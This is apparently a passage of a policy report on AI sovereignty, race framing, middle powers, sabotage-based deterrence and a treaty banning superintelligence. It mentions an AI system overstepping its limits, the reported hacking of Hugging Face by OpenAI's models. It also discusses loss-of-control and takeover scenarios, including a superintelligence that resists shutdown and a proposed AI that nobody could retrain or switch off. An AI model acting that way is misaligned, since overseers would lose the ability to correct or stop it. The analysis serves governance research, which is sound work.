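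The hardest argument for critics of racing to answer is that rule by a hostile state is terrible. People who have lived under occupation know from experience that r is below 1. Supporters of the sovereignty argument can hardly disagree, since their case depends on self-government being valuable even when nobody dies. They can't ask officials to treat losing it to an AI system as a disaster but losing it to China as tolerable.

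But they can ask what losing the race would mean. "A world that the rival leads" could be one in which China sells more AI software than the United States, or one in which Beijing chooses the American president. r might be 0.9 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. Politicians often speak as if the first led directly to the second. It would if the leader soon gained a decisive military advantage, but then all the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe would apply too. If the advantage were only modest, there would be much less to fear from coming second.

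Conquest by a human government might also be easier to reverse than conquest by an AI, as Poland's history suggests. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be much harder to remove, so r shouldn't be very high for the worst cases, but setting it to exactly 0 is hard to justify if the alternative is that everyone dies. Grace (2026) argues more broadly in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good for a country even on selfish grounds. The fact that everyone is racing doesn't prove that winning would be worthwhile.

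### Whether the wording causes racing

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, were among the first to distinguish the risks of talking about a race from the risks of being in one. They worried that both could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. More recently, a group of British experts warned that the idea of an AI arms race can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

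Talk of racing could plausibly cause racing. If Chinese officials hear Americans say that America must win, they may speed up, and Americans may then take this as proof they were right. But showing that the wording caused the racing would require evidence that a government or company acted differently because of how people described the danger. Most of the existing evidence shows only that racing and talk of racing occur together.

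Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 mentions of China by a national security commission, and they think an institution's purpose influences its language. The commission's members may have written about rivals because they already saw AI as a contest. Similarly, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for both dominance and fewer regulations, but the administration might well have wanted fewer regulations anyway.

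Companies have an obvious motive for using the language. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. These examples show what the language is used for, but not that it works. Companies presumably wouldn't pay to promote it if they thought it was useless, but Congress didn't pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws even though the ban's supporters warned about China.

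Experiments don't settle whether appeals to sovereignty encourage racing. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist article hardly changed what Americans wanted, but everyone in their study had already read that an arms race was under way. Fernández Domingos and Han told all their players that the game was an AI race, so their study can't show whether another description would have made people more careful. Players tended to take more risks when they were falling behind and when a rival took risks. If governments behave the same way, a rival's actions may influence them more than what anyone says about those actions.

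A warning could also cause racing without mentioning a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a laboratory finds a dangerous ability in its AI and publishes proof. Others learn of a danger they can protect themselves against, but competitors also learn that the laboratory may be ahead. They speed up if the second message outweighs the first. A government that announced it had found an AI system capable of disabling its own armed forces would give foreign generals the same two messages.

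Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity programme that it had been running since February. Ding says that nobody can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids, is better evidence that news of progress can make a competitor hurry. OpenAI has said that it began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

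In Ding's model, a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even when they make a rival speed up, if its only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm it. This is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory gains something else from the warning, such as a subsidy. By the same reasoning, a defence ministry that would get a larger budget by announcing a threat to the nation might do so even when silence would be safer.

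## What sovereignty means for countries without frontier AI

Most governments could not win a race to superintelligence, even if they feared losing it. The United States has about 75% of the world's computing capacity for AI, China has 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Five American companies are expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments this year, much of it for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The British government's total investment in sovereign AI is £1.6 billion.

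Britain is a middle power, an influential country that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. If sovereignty means owning its own AI, such a country needs to invest in chips, data centres and models, but if it means keeping human governments in authority, the country may need to limit the most capable systems, including any it has helped to build.

### Berger's two demands

Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, is leading ControlAI's campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" and formal recognition of superintelligence as a national and global security threat, with guardrails. She wants the investment because Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and the recognition because AI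 companies are racing towards something they admit could threaten humanity's existence.

Whether these demands conflict depends on what the money buys. Funding a British model that helps hospitals with paperwork wouldn't bring superintelligence any closer. Funding a British company to catch up with the leading American ones would, and Berger wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a threat. The same chips can be used for both, so a government that pays for data centres also has to decide what people may train in them.

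Ownership alone would not give ministers authority over a superintelligence. When Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, he described "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", according to Pinsent Masons.

Relying on foreign AI has its own dangers, as US allies learned in June 2026. The US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, because of worries about cybersecurity at home. Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in *The Moonshot* (2026) that Washington did not seriously consider the effect on its allies.

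When the Lords discussed AI and national security that month, the minister pointed to the £1.6 billion, of which £500 million is for British AI companies and £1.1 billion is for a hardware plan. The minister also said the AI Security Institute had examined Fable before its release, according to Westminster Brief. Such early access probably does more than new hardware to keep people in charge, but it depends on the goodwill of American companies. Ministers have been much more willing to grant Berger's request for investment than to limit superintelligence, and they have refused to support a ban.

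### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) sets out what might happen to middle powers if no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI systems take over the key parts of AI research.
2. The country with the best AI can then improve it fastest, so its lead keeps growing.
3. The lead eventually becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to defeat every other country.
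4. Each superpower sees this coming and races to get there first.

The race can end in three ways. One superpower may come to permanently dominate the world. A superpower that is falling behind may attack while it still can, starting a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

War is more likely if rivals can see how the leader's research is going, because they will know when their last chance to act has come. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also discusses all three dangers and notes that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth in power as a cause of war.

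Middle powers can do little about any of this on their own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a handful of years. A middle power might therefore ally itself with one superpower and hope for the best, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". Four things have to go right:

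chance of success = chance of avoiding war × chance that the patron wins × chance that it keeps control of its AI × chance that it then respects its ally's independence

Each of the four chances applies only if everything before it has gone well. If each were 80%, to take an illustrative figure, the wager would succeed only 41% of the time. They would have to average about 84% for success to be more likely than failure.

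The ally can influence some of these chances, though not always for the better. Sending chips to its patron makes the patron more likely to win, but it may also speed up the race and leave less time for safety. After the patron has won, the ally has no influence left.

Even with poor odds, the alliance may be the best choice for a country acting alone. A neutral country would face the same war and the same uncontrolled AI, and the winner would owe it nothing. The model is a much stronger argument for preventing the race than for refusing the alliance, and the same researchers have since proposed that middle powers act together to stop the race.

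### Whether a lead would last

The wager matters most if a small lead in AI grows into complete dominance. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tests a version of this idea for RAND by simulating 20 years of competition between two economies thousands of times, with randomly varied inputs. The leader's advantage faded in about a fifth of the runs, even when it began with a two-year head start. The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39% to 62% of runs, depending mainly on the head start and how quickly investment responded.

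Of those extreme cases, 96% involved an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. This supports the claim that automated AI research could make a lead permanent. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, by contrast, technical advantages fade quickly, hardware is scarce and the rivals return to rough equality.

The percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. One input determines whether a technology gap shrinks or compounds, and he let it take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal probability. Positive values mean an intelligence explosion, so about 62% of the runs assumed one from the start. He also assumed that people keep control of the AI, and he measured income rather than the ability to conquer other countries.

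His results are more useful for judging when middle powers should use their leverage. In some runs, the follower's side began restricting the leader's chips and hardware once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in about two thirds of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one. A country that makes essential chip equipment therefore can't safely wait to use its leverage until a superpower is far ahead.

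It is harder to say how close the world is to automated AI research. Leicht writes that AI agents already do much of the work in a frontier laboratory, including writing and running code, while people mostly supply the ideas. He also points out that researchers take their methods with them when they change employers, so laboratories rarely keep secrets for long. This slows the growth of any lead, though he expects laboratories to become more closed.

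Progress could also level off at roughly today's abilities, which the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) treats as plausible, along with slower, steady and faster progress. Weaker AI might still destabilise nuclear deterrence, concentrate wealth and power through mass unemployment, or manipulate voters on a huge scale. If foreign companies automated much of a middle power's economy, its government would also lose bargaining power. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, adds that the United States could tax its AI companies to support people who lost their jobs. But a middle power could do little once the money had moved from its workers to American laboratories.

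If nobody could build superintelligence, owning AI would go much further toward preserving a state's authority. The main threat would be that a foreign company or government could cut off a service the state needed, and investment at home would reduce that threat. A ban on superintelligence would do little good or harm. Uncertainty about future progress is therefore a poor reason to reject such a ban, although it is a fair objection to broader rules that would also restrict ordinary AI.

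### Four proposals for middle powers

Leicht's *The Moonshot* describes how a group of democracies could build frontier models together. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that superintelligence should refuse to crush other states. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches to sovereign AI. Frazier's *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025), published in the national security outlet Lawfare, warns that the strongest form of sovereignty through AI ownership makes an arms race more likely. None of these sources offers a good way to protect against both a foreign power and an AI system.

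| Proposal | Protection against a foreign power | Protection against an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's joint frontier models | Strong, if the project reaches the frontier | None, and it adds another developer to the race |
| Forethought's refusing superintelligence | Strong, if nobody can undo the refusal | None, and people give up the ability to correct it |
| Chatham House's four approaches | Some, against lost access and political pressure | A little, through testing and the ability to change suppliers |
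| Frazier's shared access | Weak, because it relies on other countries | Indirect, through less racing |

Leicht estimates that the joint project would cost $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. Another $65 billion would pay for staff, including about seven founders on packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. He also sets aside $80 billion for what he calls a package of bribes to keep voters' support, such as cheaper electricity.

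The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely members of the project. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. The Americans could also stop the project by refusing to sell it chips, so he proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond by withholding the chip-making machines and raw materials that American companies need. Even with this shield, he thinks the project probably won't happen. In *Import Imperatives* he recommends buying frontier AI from several suppliers and keeping less advanced systems at home.

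He dismisses the compromise of a national company that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States restricts access to its best models, such a company can't see what to copy, and if the United States allows access, importing the models is cheaper. But he overlooks temporary interruptions. A somewhat worse model could keep a tax office running while ministers spent a month negotiating with Washington, which is presumably why his own advice includes less advanced systems.

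A successful joint project would free its members from relying on American AI, but it would not help stop an AI system from escaping control, and could make an escape more likely. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a third team to two bitter rivals raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Allies might be less hostile than the teams in the model, but they would still be hurrying to catch up.

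Leicht thinks the fear of adding another competitor to the AI race is a bad reason for safety advocates to oppose European frontier models. In his view, middle powers can't steer American development, and advocates lose credibility when they ask a country to sacrifice its interests for the world's. He is probably right about the politics. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the Netherlands as much as any other country, so the Dutch government would not be sacrificing its own interests by declining to speed up the race.

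Forethought advises middle powers against building frontier models, because the United States is too far ahead. It says they should first keep as much leverage as possible by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and supporting American foreign policy in return for access. They should also be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. Later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises. These might also stop an uncontrolled AI, though it is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to them.

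If this leverage ran out, the last protection for countries without frontier AI would be a superintelligence that refused to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. Forethought thinks the United States might accept this restriction, since it has little need to conquer its allies and would gain their cooperation.

The refusal would protect those allies only if the Americans could never retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb its data centres. This meets the usual definition of loss of control in discussions of AI risk, except that people would have chosen it. Forethought admits that this involves "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI", and that checking it would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a piece of software. If the designers had made a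 mistake in the AI's goals, nobody could correct it.

In a milder version, middle powers ask the United States to publish the rules its government's AI systems follow and to build military AI that obeys international law. People would stay in charge of these systems, but a future president could change the rules.

Chatham House aims at a nearer and less dramatic future, and takes no position on which scenario for human-level AI is most likely. Its four approaches are:

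- **Specialise.** A country makes itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.
- **Align.** It commits to one superpower in return for access. The United Arab Emirates has done this with the United States, offering money, energy and sites for data centres.
- **Share.** It pools money and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do.
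- **Hedge.** It combines systems from several countries and builds its own for the most sensitive uses. Japan does something like this.

Aligning with a superpower is the same gamble as the Vassal's Wager, except that the patron isn't all-powerful. Chatham House calls it "a bet" that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access, and advises countries to put the terms in writing and plan a way out. This advice is sensible while the weaker country still has something to bargain with, but a written agreement would mean little to a superpower that could defeat everyone else.

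Hedging protects best against both threats, because a ministry that can change suppliers quickly can replace a model that starts to misbehave or one that a foreign government withdraws. Chatham House also wants countries to keep enough experts to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, but none of these measures would stop a superintelligence built elsewhere.

It regards the sale of the British company DeepMind to Google in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss. The sale was a major loss of ownership, since Britain gave up what became a frontier developer. Britain lost less authority, because much of DeepMind's research still takes place in London, where Parliament can regulate it regardless of who owns the company.

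Frazier distinguishes weak AI sovereignty, in which trusted allies supply some of what a country needs, from strong AI sovereignty, in which the country supplies everything itself. He thinks the strong form concentrates development among governments and companies with close ties to the armed forces. Military uses then take money and talent from medicine and education. Other countries respond the same way, cooperation shrinks, and the hostility each country was preparing for becomes real.

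There are signs of the trend he describes. According to Chatham House, South Korea announced a $75 billion AI investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants no critical part of the system to depend on foreigners. A Chatham House paper on the boom in defence technology (Bego, 2026) lists the pursuit of sovereign AI among the trends that could lead to a "more securitized, multipolar AI race". But most middle powers want useful AI for their own economies and public services and aren't trying to reach the frontier. Their spending adds little to the race for superintelligence unless they pool it in a project like Leicht's.

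Frazier's more modest remedy is for each government to put a share of its military AI budget, perhaps 5%, into an independent fund for uses such as health care. That would spread the benefits of AI but would not make a loss of control less likely. He also proposes a more ambitious international agreement under which countries would share AI technology by default, accept inspections and justify any restriction on security grounds. Inspections could help reveal dangerous projects, but sharing could spread dangerous abilities, so the agreement would need broad exceptions for security. The United States could have used such an exception to shut down Fable 5.

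## Deterrence and prohibition as alternatives to racing

A government that fears for its sovereignty can try to keep everyone from building superintelligence, itself included. One way is to threaten anyone who tries, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which an attack by either superpower would have destroyed both. The reasoning has five steps:

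1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower all the others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons.
2. If that state lost control of its superintelligence, the AI would threaten all the others too.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop any attempt to build one, whether they expect it to succeed or fail.
4. They are able to stop it, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that spies, hackers and missiles can reach.
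5. Each government knows this about the others, so none makes the attempt.

A government can accept the third step without deciding whether anyone could control a superintelligence, since it would lose its independence either way. It also doesn't need to expect mass death. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that security officials may call something an "existential threat" when it would take away a country's powers without wiping out humanity.

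The threats escalate in steps. A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down.

### What rivals must be able to see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, agrees that states will act to stop a rival from building one. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage probably wouldn't deter them, and sets out seven conditions for deterrence to work. It must be impossible to take the forbidden step without crossing a red line, and rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain where it is. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The punishment must outweigh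 the prize, and the other side's leaders must consider what they stand to gain and lose.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line. MIRI thinks this leaves too little time, because the automated research might produce a superintelligence before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections superintelligence would come months to years after AI research is fully automated.

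Gradual progress is a harder problem. AI agents could take over more and more of the work in frontier laboratories without any single event that justified an attack, which critics call salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line needn't be exact. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, while people outside a laboratory might not notice when its last human researcher was no longer needed.

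In his *AI Frontiers* article, Jason Ross Arnold also warns that spies can't judge progress from chips and data centres alone, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors, and senior US officials said it surprised them. Spies could also overestimate a rival's progress. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service, and Washington might mistake them for a superintelligence project and attack. If each side knows that the other could make this mistake, each has a reason to strike first.

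Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet detect. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this objection by pointing out that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on them, so deterrence can start from what the agencies know now. Their current knowledge may be enough to locate a data centre, but not to tell how close the models inside it are to automating research.

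Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, that deterrence would require AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage their work.

### Whether the threat is believable

Even a state that could see everything a rival was doing might not be able to stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier one if somebody tampers with it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's researcher had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down but stopped neither. A delay is a small punishment for a government that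 thinks it is competing for control of the world.

More destructive attacks could start a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration reserved the right to answer some cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also make its data centres harder to attack and threaten massive retaliation, which would deter sabotage instead of AI development.

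Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats a warning he and two colleagues gave earlier that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack a superintelligence project even without the doctrine, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely. They also compare sabotage to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison helps their critics more, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

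Another disagreement is about whether deterrence needs retaliation at all. In the model of nuclear war in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an attacker wins a prize if its first strike disarms the enemy, which has probability π. Otherwise it suffers destruction *D*, and either way it pays the cost of attacking, *I*. It should attack only if the prize is worth more than:

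V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and the chance of disarming the enemy is 10%. The prize must be worth more than 910 to justify an attempt. If the chance falls to 1%, the prize must be worth more than 10,000. Both sides are therefore better off waiting, which also keeps them alive.

Waiting offers no such safety in a race to build superintelligence. If the leader keeps control of its AI, the other side ends up with roughly nothing, and if the leader loses control, both are ruined. Either way, nobody is left with the means to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja can accept this, because they want states to disrupt a project before it succeeds. But their plan then depends on states attacking in time, with the poor intelligence Arnold describes.

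Proponents of deterrence are more convincing when they make modest claims about what the threat of sabotage can achieve. A country that has to defend its data centres against sabotage has less to spend on research, and if it refuses all talks and inspections, it reveals its intentions. Proponents also see deterrence as a temporary arrangement that could give states a reason to accept inspections. The dispute remains open, and in October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still referred readers to both sides.

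### Surviving the race without stopping it

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. He therefore wants each country to keep up with the other, watch for danger and make itself hard to cripple. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend resilience. They would neither try to win the race nor try to slow it down.

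This makes sense if the main threat is a surprise attack by a rival. It offers much less protection against an AI system that escapes its developers, although Mazarr's programme includes research on control. It could even make an escape more dangerous, because he wants governments to hide, disperse and fortify their AI infrastructure. That would make the infrastructure harder for a foreign enemy to destroy, but also harder for inspectors to find or for the government itself to shut down.

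### Lord Browne's case for a ban

Des Browne, a Labour peer and former British defence secretary, argued in June 2026 that states should prohibit superintelligence altogether. He had worked on nuclear disarmament for years and was about to retire from the House of Lords. His argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and no method is in sight.
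2. A superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, so it would be a threat in its own right and not merely a weapon.
3. Every state would therefore lose its sovereignty, whoever built the system, and humanity might die out.
4. No state has an interest in that.
5. So all governments should, in principle, be able to agree on a ban.

British ministers often speak of AI sovereignty. Browne uses their phrase to argue for a ban, saying that true AI sovereignty requires people to stay in control of AI. He wants Britain to start with a ban at home, as Alex Sobel's bill later proposed, and then build a coalition for a global one.

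The fourth step is sound if the first three are, but the fifth doesn't follow from it as easily. States may all want to avoid a disaster and still each want to be the one that takes a small risk of causing it. Roussel and colleagues model when this happens, using two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to finish first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses and still finishes first keeps control.

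Winning safely is worth 1, losing to the most hostile kind of rival is worth 0, and a loss of control is worth −*C* to both states. If *C* is 2, a loss of control is worse than the rival's victory by twice as much as winning is better than it. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these results:

| Rivalry | Race whatever the rival does | Pause only if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
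|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter, and luck matters little | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Bitter, and luck matters more | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| Milder, and luck matters little | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

The shared interest Browne describes is enough by itself to sustain a ban only in the last column. In the middle column, states also have to trust each other. In the first column, each state would break a ban even if it expected the other to comply.

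When one state is ahead, the two have different incentives to race. Suppose luck matters little and the leader would win 95% of the time if both states paused. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its chance of finishing first from 5% to 19%. The laggard should therefore race unless *C* is above about 3.9, while the leader should pause however small *C* is. A treaty would have to reward the weaker side for pausing or threaten it with a penalty for racing.

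All these temptations depend on a racing state's 85% chance of keeping control. If it had no chance, as Browne's first premise implies, no state would gain by racing, however much it hated its rival. Two equal states would also have no reason to abandon a mutual pause if racing left them only a 50% chance of control, because even a state certain to win the race would then have a 50% chance of winning safely, the same as if both paused.

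Browne can rely on sovereignty alone only with governments that see no hope of controlling AI. A government that expects to keep control will reject his first premise and see the ban as giving up an advantage. To persuade a government that is unsure, and that fears its rival as much as the AI, he also needs to cite the risk of extinction, which his article does.

The model is crude. Its "pause" means developing AI with complete safety, so one state still wins eventually, whereas nobody would win under Browne's ban. Roussel and colleagues also suggest that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would raise officials' estimate of *C*. But most of the government action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made dominance in AI its official aim.

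### What a verified halt would require

Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other futures. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and then controls AI development everywhere. Under a light-touch approach, companies carry on much as they do now. The last is a standoff maintained by threats of sabotage, similar to MAIM. They rate the risks as follows:

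| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other permanent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements. The favourable rating for a halt seems to assume that countries comply, and a halt that China or the United States secretly evaded would deserve a much worse rating.

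Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt to both the training and the use of dangerous AI systems, perhaps lasting decades. Few governments would agree to that today, so Barnett and Scher mainly ask them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment to stop dangerous AI everywhere if those governments ever decide to. They expect this to appeal even to people who doubt that AI will turn against humans, because the off switch would also help against terrorists.

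A halt to AI development might start with an emergency, such as an AI system escaping from its developer. Governments would deal with that first, then pause development for months or years while they set up a longer moratorium. If the United States had a big enough lead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate, which would prove that it was serious. But a pause in one country can't last, because other countries would eventually build systems that could "threaten American sovereignty", as Barnett and Scher put it. If the lead were small, the United States and China would have to stop together.

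*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Member states would locate existing AI chips, move them to places that inspectors could monitor, and track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would help uncover what inspectors missed, and violators would face sanctions and visa bans.

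The draft would also restrict research that made the rules harder to check, because a ban based on counting chips fails if somebody learns to build a superintelligence with very few. Inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips more easily than a new research idea. Researchers are still working out how to verify and enforce such agreements, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods for doing so.

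All this would require states to give up some of the authority they wanted to protect. Foreign inspectors would work inside their data centres, perhaps near military facilities, and an international body might decide what their scientists could study. Barnett and Scher admit that somebody could abuse an off switch to gain power, and hope that joint control would prevent it. Deterrence requires a similar sacrifice, though nobody votes on it, because each country must leave its data centres exposed to foreign attack.

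### The campaign for a treaty

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, the group behind the British draft bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published on 23 September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Barnett and Scher also caution against relying on warnings, because evidence that alarms one official may not alarm another.

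The next day, Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, to world leaders who had called at the United Nations for restraint in the race to superintelligence. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that verification is possible because so few companies make what frontier AI requires. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips using ASML's machines, and most of the designs come from Nvidia in California. The data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images.

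Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what anyone is training inside it, so the MIRI draft includes inspectors. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make a ban impossible to monitor within a few years. That is a good reason to hurry, but it also makes it doubtful that a ban could last for decades.

Browne points to nuclear weapons as evidence that rivals can cooperate, since nobody has used one in war since 1945. But several countries built nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread. The world survived this because a country can own a bomb without using it. On his premises, a single superintelligence would be a catastrophe as soon as it existed, so a ban would have to work much better than nuclear non-proliferation has.

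If a country refused to join, Miotti would have members respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went further in a 2023 Time article, writing that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI recalls. Prohibition enforced this way depends on the same kind of threat as MAIM. It still has an advantage, because members would have agreed on the red line in advance and could draw it at chip manufacture or concentration, long before anyone automated AI research.

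### What a government has to believe

Governments that share the same fear for their sovereignty can choose different policies because they disagree about three other matters:

| Question | Racing | Deterrence | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people control a superintelligence? | Probably, even if they hurry | Perhaps, but a rival's would be intolerable either way | Not with any method likely to be ready in time |
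| What does the rival intend? | To build one first, whatever it promises | To build one first unless the cost is too high | To do without one if everyone else does |
| What can each side verify? | Too little to rely on an agreement | Enough to spot a dangerous project and disrupt it | Enough to find a forbidden project while it is still harmless |

Of the alternatives to racing, deterrence requires the smallest change of mind from a government. It can keep trusting its own engineers and distrusting its rival, as long as it realises that the rival could wreck its project or start a war over it. Evidence that foreign spies were already inside its laboratories might be enough to convince it. If it later believed that its data centres were safe from attack, it would have reason to race again.

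A government would move from deterrence to prohibition if it decided that sabotage only delays a determined rival and that inspectors could see more than spies. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to prohibition, since a country is unlikely to stop voluntarily unless it can catch and punish cheats. A false alarm that nearly caused a war might also push governments toward prohibition, but it could just as easily convince each side that it should have attacked sooner.

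Going directly from racing to prohibition is harder, because a government has to become more worried about its own AI and more confident about its rival. A failure in one of its own laboratories that its best engineers couldn't explain would probably worry it more than any foreign warning. The talks with Beijing that Mark Beall proposed to Congress could help build confidence by letting each side find out whether the other also feared losing control. Both would need to know that before either could safely stop.

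A ban could also collapse if scientists found a reliable way to control superintelligence. Browne's first premise would then be false, but governments would still fear a rival's superintelligence and might start racing again as soon as the discovery was announced. Barnett and Scher mention a single international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, as one way to resume development, but largely leave the question for later. Unless a treaty settled in advance who could build the first controllable superintelligence, its members would have a reason to prepare for that race in secret.
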